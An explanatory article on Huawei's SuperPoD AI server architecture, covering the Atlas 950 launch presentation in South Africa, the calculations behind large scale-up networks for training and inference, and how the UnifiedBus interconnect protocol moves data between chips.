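# Huawei's SuperPoD server architecture for AI: Atlas 950, UnifiedBus and Peerium

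## What did Huawei announce?

SuperPoD is a server architecture for artificial intelligence from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. It joins many servers, with up to thousands of AI chips, so tightly that software can treat them as one computer. Huawei sells the AI machines under the name Atlas. In late October 2026, it presented the Atlas line to South African buyers at AI Expo Africa, a two-day trade show at the Sandton Convention Centre in Johannesburg. Gibson (2026) covered the presentation in *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture*, for the trade site IT-Online on 29 October. Clinton George, a solution architect in Huawei's computing sales department, gave the presentation and said the launch would come towards the end of the year.

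George described a range that runs from single AI cards to machines for large data centres. The top machine is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for training and running large models. The smaller Atlas 850E, which was due within weeks, is air-cooled, so it can go into a standard data centre. Huawei also planned an all-in-one appliance, set up in advance for more than 60 uses. In its original launch release, Huawei (2025) described the Atlas 950 as a single machine that is both water-cooled and cableless, so Gibson's account of separate water-cooled and cableless versions looks like a slip.

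### From chip to SuperPoD

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic in neural networks, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Huawei sells its AI chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), under the name Ascend. A server is a computer that houses a few such chips with general-purpose processors, memory and network connections; Huawei's Atlas 850 has eight NPUs. Servers sit in racks, also called cabinets. According to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, each Atlas 950 cabinet holds 64 NPUs. A full system has 128 of these cabinets, for a total of 8,192 NPUs, plus 32 cabinets of communications equipment.

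A chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. According to Huawei, the Ascend 950DT, the chip for the Atlas 950, has 144 gigabytes of HBM and can read it at 4 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 36 milliseconds. The chip's links to other chips carry 2 terabytes per second in total, so moving the same amount of data over them would take at least twice as long. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced these specifications in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), more than a year before the chip was due, so they are design figures rather than measurements of a machine in use.

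Terabytes per second measure bandwidth, the amount of data a connection moves in a given time. Latency is the delay before the data arrive. Xu gave a latency of 2.1 microseconds (millionths of a second) between NPUs in different cabinets. In that time, a connection of 2 terabytes per second could move about 4 megabytes. Extra bandwidth therefore does little to speed up messages much smaller than that, because latency accounts for most of their travel time.

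How much either quantity matters depends on the job. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Developers then usually add post-training, further rounds that teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A large training run occupies a whole group of chips for weeks, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Inference consists of many short jobs, often with a person waiting for the answer.

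Two kinds of network connect the chips. A scale-up network is fast, has low delay, and binds chips into a single tightly coupled group. A scale-out network is slower and more general, often a form of Ethernet, and connects these groups to one another. Traditionally, the chips sit in separate servers and share data and work over a network, as Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture designed to make 1 million AI chips work* explains. Huawei extends the scale-up network across many racks. Everything on that network forms one SuperPoD, and several connected SuperPoDs form what Huawei calls a SuperCluster.

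The phrase "one computer" describes how programs work across the hardware, which is still a hall full of separate cabinets. Xu defined a SuperPoD as a single logical machine whose physical parts "learn, think, and reason as one", which is advertising language. Gibson's definition is more useful because it includes unified memory addressing, in which the memory of different servers shares one set of addresses, so a chip can read from or write to another server's memory by address.

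### The case George made in Sandton

George gave three reasons why customers would want such a machine. The first was that compute use can grow as much as tenfold after a model's initial training. Gibson gives no baseline for that figure, and it is unclear whether the growth comes from post-training alone or also from everyday use of the finished model. The second reason was multimodal work, in which models handle images, sound or video as well as text. This takes more processing power and memory. Both are plausible reasons to want a bigger machine, but they don't establish how big it should be or why customers should choose Huawei's.

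The remaining reason was speed of response. According to George, AI earphones, glasses and phones are starting to need answers in under 10 milliseconds, which "traditional compute" cannot provide. This is harder to accept as it stands. Xu put the best existing latency between NPUs in different cabinets at about 3 microseconds, against 2.1 for Huawei's design, so each exchange between chips saves less than one microsecond. It would take more than a thousand consecutive exchanges to save the user one millisecond (1,000 microseconds). Large models spread over many chips do need long chains of exchanges, and higher bandwidth shortens them further, so the gain may well be real. But the request also has to travel to the data centre and back. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes up the entire 10 milliseconds.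 For someone wearing AI glasses in Johannesburg, having a data centre nearby would probably matter more than how its chips are wired.

In Shanghai a year earlier, Xu had given another reason for the design that is absent from the Sandton coverage. He said Huawei has no access to the most advanced chip manufacturing processes, so it chose to concentrate on connecting more chips. He said only that everyone knew why, presumably meaning US export controls. This explains why Huawei emphasizes the connections much more than the individual chip. It doesn't contradict George, since a customer may have good uses for thousands of tightly linked chips whatever led Huawei to build them that way.

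George also tried to reassure buyers who already own other equipment. "This is not a replacement for anything," George said, calling the Atlas line an alternative. According to George, customers could expand as needed without ripping out whole systems, and with "no forced migration" to proprietary ones (the words "to proprietary ones" are Gibson's paraphrase). This is easy to believe if it means that a company can keep its present servers and add Atlas machines next to them. It cannot mean that the new machines are free of Huawei-specific technology, because they use Huawei's own chips, interconnect protocol (UnifiedBus) and software layer for programming the chips (CANN). Huawei has published the protocol's specifications and has been releasing CANN as open source, which lowers the risk of being locked in, but existing programs still have to run on a different platform.

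The presentation reportedly also cited the spread of open AI models. George said that the performance gap between open and closed models had essentially disappeared, which makes it easier for a company to choose its own hardware and run a model on it. He overstated this, since the best open models still trail the strongest closed ones by some months, but that lag may not matter for many business uses.

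Gibson reports no prices, benchmark results or delivery volumes. The article names no South African customer and doesn't mention Ascend, UnifiedBus or Peerium (Huawei's name for the computing architecture behind its SuperPoDs), so readers can't tell which chips the machines contain. It does say that Huawei's partners include more than 2,000 independent software vendors worldwide, in more than 20 industries, with over 6,700 products between them. These figures don't indicate how fast an Atlas 950 runs or when a buyer would receive one.

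George said that the architecture had "real market validation". Huawei has some basis for this, but the sales record is for an earlier product, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. According to Xu, the company had deployed more than 300 of these for over 20 customers by September 2025. Each has at most 384 chips, fewer than a twentieth of the Atlas 950's maximum. SuperPoDs with the Ascend 950DT were still in testing when journalists questioned Xu on 17 September 2026, six weeks before the Sandton report, according to Huawei's (2026) summary of the session.

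### How new was the architecture?

The design had been public for more than a year by the time of the Sandton show. Huawei began research on UnifiedBus in 2019 and started delivering the Atlas 900 A3, which uses version 1.0 of the protocol, in March 2025. It gave the larger presentation on 18 September 2025 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai, where Xu released the technical specifications of UnifiedBus 2.0 and promised the Atlas 950 for the fourth quarter of 2026. On the same day Yang Chaobin, the head of Huawei's information and communications technology business, formally launched the SuperPoD architecture with products including the Atlas 950 and the air-cooled Atlas 850.

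On 1 March 2026, Huawei (2026) announced the Atlas 950's global market debut at MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's trade fair. In a 2026 article published before October, ITWeb also described the Atlas 950 as part of Huawei's offer at a company event in Johannesburg. iAfrica reported that in Egypt, the Huawei sales executive Tony Wu spoke of a SuperPoD architecture and a product range covering AI cards, enterprise data centres and large data centres. George's outline in Sandton was almost the same, and it resembles the one in Yang's speech of September 2025, so Huawei was evidently adapting a standard presentation for each audience.

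Reports disagree about when the public could first see the hardware. Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, wrote in July that the Atlas 950 would have its first public display at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, four months after its Barcelona debut. Perhaps Huawei showed less of the system in Barcelona, or perhaps the July report meant a first showing in China. By that summer, other Chinese companies were also pursuing machines of this type, generally called supernodes, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) described as a trend across the industry. The article quoted a comparison with an orchestra, in which each card may play well alone but all of them have to play the piece together. It also quoted a senior vice-president of Moore Threads, a rival Chinese chip company, who complained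 about the burden on developers of adapting to every vendor's tools.

Huawei introduced the name Peerium last, on 17 September 2026 at that year's Shanghai conference, a full year after it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. It called the SuperPoD and the clusters made from it the first generation of products built on the Peerium architecture. Huawei's main claim was that a million processors could work as one computer, but the largest installation in the release was a cluster of 256,000 cards, which Huawei said it was already deploying.

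At the same conference Huawei presented the successor system, the Atlas 960. Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, reported Huawei's claim that it is the industry's first supernode with near-packaged optics, modules beside the chip package that turn electrical signals into light. Some coverage made older parts sound new. McCallion (2026), in *Infrastructure and agents take center stage at Huawei Connect 2026*, called UnifiedBus a new interconnect architecture, though its specifications had been out for a year. George's October description of the Atlas line as "a new option" was fair for South African customers, who would soon be able to buy it, although the underlying design was already familiar.

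### After the presentation

George's date matched Huawei's wider timetable. In the September question session, Xu had said that large-scale supply of SuperPoDs with the Ascend 950DT would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Huawei's summary, he also warned that only limited volumes would go abroad. No South African launch of the Atlas 950 or the Atlas 850E had been reported by 5 December 2026. The year is not over, so the Atlas 950 may not be delayed, but the Atlas 850E, which George had expected within weeks, seems to be late unless Huawei released it without publicity.

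Huawei did stay active in South Africa. At a Cape Town forum in November, it launched a white paper on designing and building AI data centres for African conditions, which Huawei (2026) publicised on 26 November. Snehar Shah, a board member of the Africa Data Centres Association, said there that Africa has almost 20 per cent of the world's population but as little as 0.6 per cent of its data centres, with even fewer ready for AI. That shortage affects the Atlas plans because a full Atlas 950 takes up about 1,000 square metres and needs liquid cooling. The air-cooled 850E is likely to suit far more of South African companies' existing buildings.

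The closest thing to a follow-up was a rental service, in which customers pay for computing time on machines that Huawei runs. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China on 30 November, two months after its commercial start in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The company said the platform is designed to sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, and that it processes 20 per cent more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) than the previous generation. TechNode does not list the countries covered. Huawei has run cloud data centres in South Africa since 2019, but it is not publicly known whether any of them contain the new chips.

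## Why do many AI chips need to work as one computer?

Large AI models are too big for the memory of one chip, and a single chip would take far too long to train them. Developers therefore spread a model over many chips, each of which must regularly wait for results from the others. If those results arrive slowly, expensive chips stand idle. Huawei said in Barcelona that conventional clusters cannot handle models with trillions of parameters, because larger clusters often run less efficiently and are frequently interrupted.

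*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in November, makes a more exact argument by working out from the models what the chips have to exchange. The first author, Tingting Xu, works at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and the co-authors include staff of Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba. Huawei and Alibaba promote interconnects that the survey covers, so they have an interest in the conclusion that such networks matter. However, the calculations use published details of models, and anyone can redo them.

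### Fitting the model into memory

Their first formula gives the smallest number of chips whose combined memory can hold a model:

chips ≥ (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ (usable share × memory per chip)

Xu and colleagues apply it to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model is a good example because Meta published its dimensions and described how it was trained, though it is far behind today's frontier. Its 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of HBM, of which the survey counts 80 per cent as usable, or 64 gigabytes. Dividing 810 by 64 gives 12.7, so the model needs at least 13 chips, which leaves almost no room for working data.

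Training takes much more memory. For every parameter, the chips must also store a gradient (a number showing how to adjust it), a more precise copy and some running averages. Xu and colleagues allow 16 bytes per parameter for all of this, which raises the minimum to 102 chips. The real minimum is higher, because this estimate leaves out the activations, the intermediate results that pass from one part of the model to the next. According to *TRANSIT* (2026), a paper on training across many servers, one set-up for training Llama 4 Scout needed about 4.3 terabytes. Scout has about 109 billion parameters, so 16 bytes for each would account for only 1.7 terabytes.

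Training a large model takes far more chips for calculation than for memory. To train Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens in 60 days, with each chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a developer would need about 18,500 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000. But the chips don't all have to share one fast scale-up network. The survey divides the roughly 18,500 chips into 145 groups of 128, each with its own copy of the model, and the groups can exchange results over the slower scale-out network. The demands on the scale-up network therefore depend mainly on the traffic inside each group.

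### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for every token and multiplies it by large tables of parameters. Many recent models have mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many separate sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. Developers can divide a language model across chips in four main ways, and they usually combine several.

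| Kind of parallelism | What each chip or group gets | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model and a share of the examples or requests | Gradients, in training only | Once per adjustment of the parameters |
| Pipeline | A run of consecutive layers | Activations going forward and, in training, gradients coming back | Each time a batch moves on to the next run of layers |
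| Tensor | A slice of the tables inside every layer | Partial results, which the chips have to combine | Usually at least twice per layer |
| Expert | Some of the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | Activations of tokens, sent to their experts and back | Twice per mixture-of-experts layer |

Tensor parallelism puts the most pressure on the network. If eight chips each hold an eighth of a table, each can calculate only part of the output, and the chips have to add all eight parts together before they can start the next step. An operation that involves a whole group of chips is called a collective. The chips often have no other work to do during this one, so the time it takes adds directly to the total computing time.

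Expert parallelism creates a different problem. Any chip may have to send tokens to any other, and nobody knows in advance which experts each token will go to. Links to popular experts get crowded while others are almost empty.

Data and pipeline parallelism are easier to rely on because they communicate less often, but *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) explains the limits of both. More data parallelism requires more examples per adjustment, and beyond some point this makes the trained model worse. A pipeline leaves chips idle while it fills and empties, and the idle share grows as developers divide the same examples among more copies of the model. A pipeline also can't split a single layer, and much of the growth in models has come from larger layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter version but only 1.6 times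 as many layers.

How a model is split across chips can greatly affect how long a person waits for an answer. In one test in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), a model split by tensor parallelism over eight GPUs produced its first token after 70 milliseconds, while the other arrangements took between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds.

Developers therefore match each kind of traffic to the part of the network that suits it. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip company HiSilicon, points out in *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) that chips synchronize less often as the group gets wider. Tensor parallelism belongs among the closest chips, pipelines can cross between racks, and data parallelism can even span separate data halls. This pattern is the starting point for Nested BSP, the programming model behind Peerium.

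### How fast the links have to be

Xu and colleagues estimate the duration of a collective with a standard formula:

time ≈ rounds × latency + data sent per chip ÷ bandwidth

A round is a step that can't begin until the previous one has finished. Because transfer sizes vary, the same model can need high bandwidth at one moment and low latency at another.

Bandwidth matters most when the model reads a long text. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers, so a batch of 8,192 tokens, at two bytes per number, forms a 268-megabyte block. Suppose eight chips each have a partial version of this block and all need the sum. In a common method, the chips form a ring and divide the block into eighths. Over seven rounds they pass pieces to their neighbours and add them up, and over seven more they pass the finished pieces around. Each chip sends 14 eighths of the block, or about 470 megabytes.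 To finish in 2 milliseconds, it has to send about 235 gigabytes per second. If each round has a latency of 2 microseconds, the 14 rounds add only about 0.03 milliseconds.

The survey assumes the 2-millisecond limit without deriving it, but the limit is sensible. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed take roughly 17 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one layer on this batch. Two collectives of 2 milliseconds each add about a quarter to that. A current scale-out network adapter carries at most 100 gigabytes per second. Each collective would take 4.7 milliseconds over it, and the two together would add more than half. The job would still run, but the chips would spend much more time waiting.

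When the model writes its answer, it produces one token at a time, so the block shrinks to 33 kilobytes. A link of 235 gigabytes per second can move that in a fraction of a microsecond. But each token requires 252 collectives, two in each of 126 layers, and they run one after another. If each token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that, each collective has only 4 to 10 microseconds.

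The ring method would miss this target even if every round took one microsecond, so software has to use methods with fewer rounds. Huawei gives a latency of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, which leaves time for at most four rounds, and only if the software adds no delay. These small delays occur hundreds of times for every token, so they are a much better argument for low latency than George's AI glasses.

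The survey's mixture-of-experts example is DeepSeek-V3, which sends each token to eight of 256 experts. If a chip has 512 tokens and all the chosen experts are on other chips, it has to send about 59 megabytes and later receive about as much back. To do both within half a millisecond to a millisecond, it needs 117 to 235 gigabytes per second, similar to the tensor-parallel case. The example involves a group of 64 chips, all of which may be sending at once.

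Xu and colleagues arrive at a group of 16 chips for answering requests with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta also used 16 chips, in two servers of eight, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between them, so only chips in the same server needed the fastest links to each other.

### From tens of chips to thousands

These examples support scale-up networks of tens or hundreds of chips, while a full Atlas 950 has 8,192. Xu and colleagues warn that the number of chips a job uses does not show how many must share a scale-up network. A case for networks of thousands of chips has to rest on larger models or other kinds of work.

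Liao used training to make such a case when journalists questioned him in September, according to Huawei's summary. He expected six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and said these sizes roughly match the memory of a SuperPoD. This is consistent with the survey's formula of 16 bytes per parameter, by which a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 160 terabytes. An Ascend 950DT has about 115 gigabytes of usable memory under the 80 per cent rule, so the model needs at least 1,400 chips or so. A model with 40 trillion parameters needs at least about 5,600, or two-thirds of an Atlas 950, before counting activations.

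By this calculation, such a model could fit in one SuperPoD, but developers already train models across many smaller groups. During training, each copy of DeepSeek-V3 used 1,024 GPUs, and each group of 64 GPUs that shared the experts spanned eight servers on the cluster network. The main training experiments in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) used servers with only eight tightly linked GPUs, so any larger group had to communicate over InfiniBand, a scale-out network.

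Liao's own paper weakens the case further. It proposes that a job can spread across slower levels of a machine if the programmer can cut it into smaller problems of the same kind that exchange little data. Jobs that fail this test should stay inside one SuperPoD. AI training passes with one of the highest ratings in the paper, although Liao notes that the volume of traffic can strain the outer levels. By this test, searching a large, irregular network of data needs thousands of tightly linked chips more than training a language model does.

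There is better evidence that larger groups make training more efficient. Arfeen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia compared clusters for training a model with 480 billion parameters. With about 8,000 GPUs in the cluster, the size of the tightly linked groups made little difference. With about 32,000, GPU utilization was 87 per cent in groups of 32 and 68 per cent in groups of eight. So a laboratory with a very large cluster has a reason to want bigger groups. But the comparison is weak evidence about going from hundreds to thousands of GPUs per group, and the gain from each further increase may well be smaller.

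Mixture-of-experts models also need many chips, because all the experts have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. Kimi K3, an open model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill at least 49 Ascend 950DTs. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), once there are many more chips than experts chosen per token, adding chips increases the traffic very little, up to the point where every expert has its own chip. Communication slows down when the group outgrows the fast network and some traffic moves to the slower one. *HybridEP* (2025) describes expert parallelism as especially sensitive to slow links, unlike data and pipeline parallelism.

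How much bandwidth a mixture-of-experts model needs depends on the software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that overlaps communication with calculation, so that chips work on some tokens while others are in transit. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the paper calculates that one gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the Ascend 950DT at a thousand trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At DeepSeek's ratio, the chip would need about 164 gigabytes per second, which two fast scale-out adapters could supply. The ratio doesn't account for latency, so it applies best to training and large batches, where chips have plenty of other work to do during a transfer. The calculation is still a serious objection to the idea that mixture-of-experts models need very large scale-up networks.

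Long contexts also increase the demand for memory. While a model answers, it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article on the Chinese trade site IT168, cites AI agents that need contexts of around a million tokens as a reason to care more about the whole system than about single chips. Based on its published dimensions, Llama 3.1 405B would need about half a megabyte of cache per token, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million tokens. That would fit in the usable memory of five Ascend 950DTs. A thousand such users would need thousands of chips, but their requests are independent, so an operator can put them on separate machines.

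Reliability is a weaker argument for large groups, and may count against them. The IT168 article presents Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days, on about 16,000 GPUs, as a limit of ordinary clusters. But Arfeen and colleagues, citing Meta's report, attribute 78 per cent of failures to hardware. Faster links don't stop chips from breaking, and they can make each failure more disruptive. If 64 chips share every layer, one broken chip stops the other 63. In a cluster of 32,000 chips, a 0.1 per cent failure rate would then put about 6 per cent of them out of use. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting the damaged group continue with fewer chips, which in their simulations reduced the throughput loss to 3 per cent or less.

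The time formula also leaves out an important delay that comes with size, because it treats synchronization as part of a fixed latency, as if all the chips reached each collective together. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 collectives while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight Nvidia GPUs. Identical chips with identical work arrived hundreds or even thousands of microseconds apart. In a group of eight, waiting for the slowest chip took up nearly 40 per cent of tensor-parallel communication time. Most of the delay came from small differences in how long the same multiplication took on different chips. Holding the chips' clock speeds constant reduced the wait but slowed training by up to 14 per cent.

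Faster links can't shorten this wait, which grows with the group because a larger group is more likely to include an unusually slow chip. In simulations by Devraj and colleagues, going from 72 to 144 GPUs added as much communication time as was saved by doubling each GPU's bandwidth. With the most switching capacity they tried, the best group size was 56 GPUs when they counted the wait and 96 when they ignored it.

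They used a 70-billion-parameter model and simulated at most 144 GPUs, so these numbers don't apply directly to an Atlas 950 running a mixture-of-experts model. Software can also divide a SuperPoD into many small groups, and a large network lets operators choose their size for each job. Using small groups would limit the waiting but not end it, since Devraj and colleagues found that delays in one tensor-parallel group spread to the others through the traffic between them.

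## How does UnifiedBus carry data between chips?

UnifiedBus is an interconnect protocol, a set of rules for moving data between the parts of a computer. The rules cover how to address memory, how to format a request for it, and what to do when bits arrive damaged. Most data centres use different protocols for different distances, but Huawei uses the same one inside a server, between the cabinets of a SuperPoD and between SuperPoDs. Much of Huawei's case for UnifiedBus is that using one protocol reduces delay.

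### Many protocols or one

In a typical AI server, the general-purpose processor (CPU) reaches its devices over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for plug-in cards. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink. Traffic to distant racks goes through a network card onto InfiniBand or Ethernet. In *UB-mesh*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Liao (2025) listed nine protocols that UnifiedBus could replace, including some for storage and for calls between programs.

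An engineer who worked on the early design explains why this division made sense in *a story of unified bus* (2025). A bus such as PCIe gives all its devices one set of addresses, and its delays can be as short as nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but it connects only a few devices over short distances. A network such as Ethernet connects tens of thousands of machines, but its more elaborate rules for forwarding and congestion cause delays of microseconds or more. Huawei designed UnifiedBus to combine the speed of a bus with the reach of a network.

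Bojie Li (2026), in *OpenURMA*, an open implementation of UnifiedBus from the company Pine AI, breaks down the delay in the usual fast method, remote direct memory access (RDMA). In RDMA, a network card reads another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. But the card sits behind PCIe, and even a read of 64 bytes has to cross PCIe four times:

1. The CPU writes a request into its own memory and signals the card.
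2. The card fetches the request.
3. The card sends it, receives the answer and records that the job is complete.
4. The CPU reads that record.

These crossings take about 1.5 of the 2 microseconds that the whole read lasts. The journey over the wire takes only about 0.2.

Liao made a similar comparison when journalists questioned him in September, according to 中国经济网's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), a Chinese record of the session. He said that changing from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least microseconds, while a UnifiedBus packet can pass from the scale-up to the scale-out network in perhaps 150 nanoseconds. At Hot Chips, he had given the same figure for the latency of a single hop. The figures match because both networks use the same protocol, so a packet crosses between them in one ordinary hop.

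Li's breakdown makes the microsecond-scale delay on the other side of the comparison believable, but it attributes most of that delay to the trips to and from the network card and very little to translating packets. A manufacturer could therefore avoid much of the delay by building the network controller into the chip, even if the data centre kept using several protocols.

Links that use the same protocol can also differ in speed. Eric Xu told the same journalists that UnifiedBus carries up to 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets, according to 中国经济网. That is well below the 2 terabytes per second that Huawei gives for all of an Ascend 950DT's links combined.

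### One memory access, layer by layer

Suppose a program on a CPU in one cabinet needs 64 bytes from memory in another. UnifiedBus, like most protocols, divides the work of fetching them among layers.

The transaction layer handles the operation itself. In Li's account, a UnifiedBus controller sits on the chip's internal bus, close to the processor cores, and some of the processor's addresses refer to remote memory. When a program uses one of these addresses in a load (the ordinary instruction for reading memory), the controller turns the instruction into a read request, and the load waits until the data come back. A store, the instruction for writing, works similarly.

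The transport layer, below this, manages each transfer from end to end. It numbers the packets, resends lost ones and slows the sender when the network is congested. Small reads like this one skip that layer and take a lighter route for loads and stores, which Wei describes in *Debriefing the Open Innovation Platform for UnifiedBus*, a presentation from Huawei's Network Technology Laboratory. This saves time but leaves the layers underneath to handle errors and congestion. Wei adds that larger and more complex scale-up networks will need new ways to control such traffic, so Huawei evidently considers the problem unsolved.

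In the network layer, switches look up each packet's address in a table and forward the packet. According to Xu and colleagues, UnifiedBus uses 32-bit addresses within a domain (the set of devices on the same scale-up network) and 128-bit addresses between domains. Thirty-two bits allow about 4.3 billion addresses, far more than the 8,192 NPUs of a full Atlas 950 need. In a packet that carries both a source and a destination address, the shorter form saves 24 bytes, which is a lot when the packet holds only 64 bytes of data.

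The data link layer controls each link separately. The receiving end grants credits according to its free buffer space, and the sending end uses them up as it transmits, so it cannot send more than the receiver has room for. If a frame (the unit of data on a link) arrives damaged, the sending end of that link resends it, so the original sender doesn't have to start over. Longer links need larger buffers because credits take longer to return. A signal takes about a microsecond to travel 100 metres of fibre and back, so a link of that length carrying 100 gigabytes per second needs roughly 100 kilobytes of buffer to stay busy.

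The physical layer, the lowest layer of UnifiedBus, turns bits into electrical or optical signals and adds extra data for repairing errors. According to Xu and colleagues, it uses the Reed–Solomon code RS(128,120), in which each block of 128 symbols contains 120 data symbols and eight check symbols. This code can repair up to four damaged symbols per block, and the check symbols use 6.25 per cent of the capacity. The code common on high-speed Ethernet links can repair up to 15 damaged symbols per block, but its blocks are 544 symbols long, so the receiver has to collect more data before it can finish checking each one. Huawei seems to have accepted weaker repair to reduce delay, with retransmission as the backup.

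At the far end, another controller reads the 64 bytes and sends them back the same way, without using the CPU there. The data arrive in the processor register specified in the original load.

For large transfers, the program instead puts a description of the job in a queue, and the hardware copies the data in the background. These transfers use the transport layer, where UnifiedBus differs most from RDMA. RDMA keeps a record called a queue pair for every combination of a local program and a remote endpoint. With 1,024 of each, that makes more than a million records. At 512 bytes each, they take up 537 megabytes, too much for the memory inside a network card.

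UnifiedBus keeps one record for each local endpoint, called a jetty, and one for each remote machine. The total number of records is therefore the sum of the two counts rather than their product, and Li calculates that the same case needs about 110 kilobytes. That is little enough memory for the controller to fit on the chip, but each packet needs an extra lookup.

The saving probably matters more for a cloud server running many programs than for an AI chip. A chip with one process and 8,191 partners would need only about 4 megabytes of queue pairs, assuming one pair per partner.

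### Keeping data in order

When a chip writes a block of results into another chip's memory, the receiving program needs a signal that the block has arrived. One way to provide it is to write the data and then change a flag, a second value that the receiver checks. If the flag update arrives before the data, the receiver reads old numbers and the calculation goes wrong without any error message.

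A protocol can prevent this by keeping everything in order, but then one delayed packet holds up all those behind it. UnifiedBus lets software choose how much ordering to enforce. Xu and colleagues describe two transport modes, one reliable and ordered, the other unreliable and unordered. Li describes finer controls that let a program set whether packets may take different routes, whether an operation must wait for the previous one, and in what order the hardware reports finished jobs. A program can also insert a barrier that holds back later operations until earlier ones are done. Adding up gradients needs little ordering, since the sum is the same in any order apart from small rounding differences.

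Relaxed ordering also makes it easier to spread traffic over several routes. UnifiedBus can balance the load per flow, which keeps all packets of one transfer on the same route, or per packet. Xu and colleagues note that per-packet balancing distributes traffic more evenly but mixes up the order of arrival. Per-packet balancing therefore suits transfers in which order doesn't matter.

Where order does matter, Wei says that enforcing it in a straightforward way at the sender adds a round trip. Enforcing it at the receiver adds less delay, but the chip needs extra buffer space to sort what arrives. At Huawei's stated latency between cabinets, a round trip adds at least 2.1 microseconds, a large part of the 4 to 10 microseconds available for each collective in the Llama 3.1 405B example. Wei lists better ordering methods among the problems Huawei wants academic researchers to work on.

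UnifiedBus can also send data and a notification in a single write. As *a story of unified bus* explains, a program can attach an eight-byte value to the write, and the receiving hardware reports that value once the data are in place. InfiniBand has long had a similar operation with a four-byte value, although the post presents the UnifiedBus version as an innovation.

### What the latency figures cover

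Huawei has published several easily confused latency figures for UnifiedBus. One is 2.1 microseconds between cabinets, which Converge Digest also reported for the Atlas 950's successor. Another, from Liao's 2026 paper, is about 100 nanoseconds for a round trip.

| Latency | What it covers | Who gave it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 nanoseconds | A round trip with memory semantics | Liao | Statement without a described test |
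| About 150 nanoseconds | One hop, or the passage from scale-up to scale-out | Liao | Statement without a described test |
| About 500 nanoseconds | Fetching 64 bytes from another machine's memory | Li | Simulation |
| 2.1 microseconds | NPU to NPU in different cabinets | Huawei | Design figure |

The 100-nanosecond round trip can apply only to close neighbours. Passing through one switch in each direction would take 300 nanoseconds at Liao's figure for a hop. Even without switches or processing, a signal can travel only about 10 metres and back in 100 nanoseconds. Liao's claim of a roughly 500-fold improvement uses TCP/IP as the baseline, the general internet protocol, with round trips of tens of microseconds. AI clusters generally use RDMA, and compared with the 2 microseconds in Li's breakdown, the improvement would be 20-fold.

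The 2.1-microsecond delay is the most useful figure for a large machine. If it is a one-way figure, five switch hops at 150 nanoseconds each would account for 0.75 microseconds of it, and 100 metres of fibre for about 0.5. The rest would have to come from the chips at either end or from software. Faster switches would therefore reduce only the 0.75 microseconds, which is just over a third of the total.

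Li's simulation is the best evidence from outside Huawei. Li modelled UnifiedBus and ordinary RDMA with the same tools, so that both models rest on the same assumptions, and simulated a 64-byte fetch over each. The fetch took about 500 nanoseconds over UnifiedBus and 2,186 over RDMA, or 4.4 times as long. The RDMA model's write latencies were within 5 per cent of published figures for Nvidia's ConnectX-7 network card.

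That check supports the RDMA side of the comparison, but there was no open UnifiedBus hardware to check the UnifiedBus side against. The main simulator also covers only two machines, so the result is weak evidence of how UnifiedBus performs when thousands of chips compete for the same links. Still, the result makes a severalfold gain plausible for small reads.

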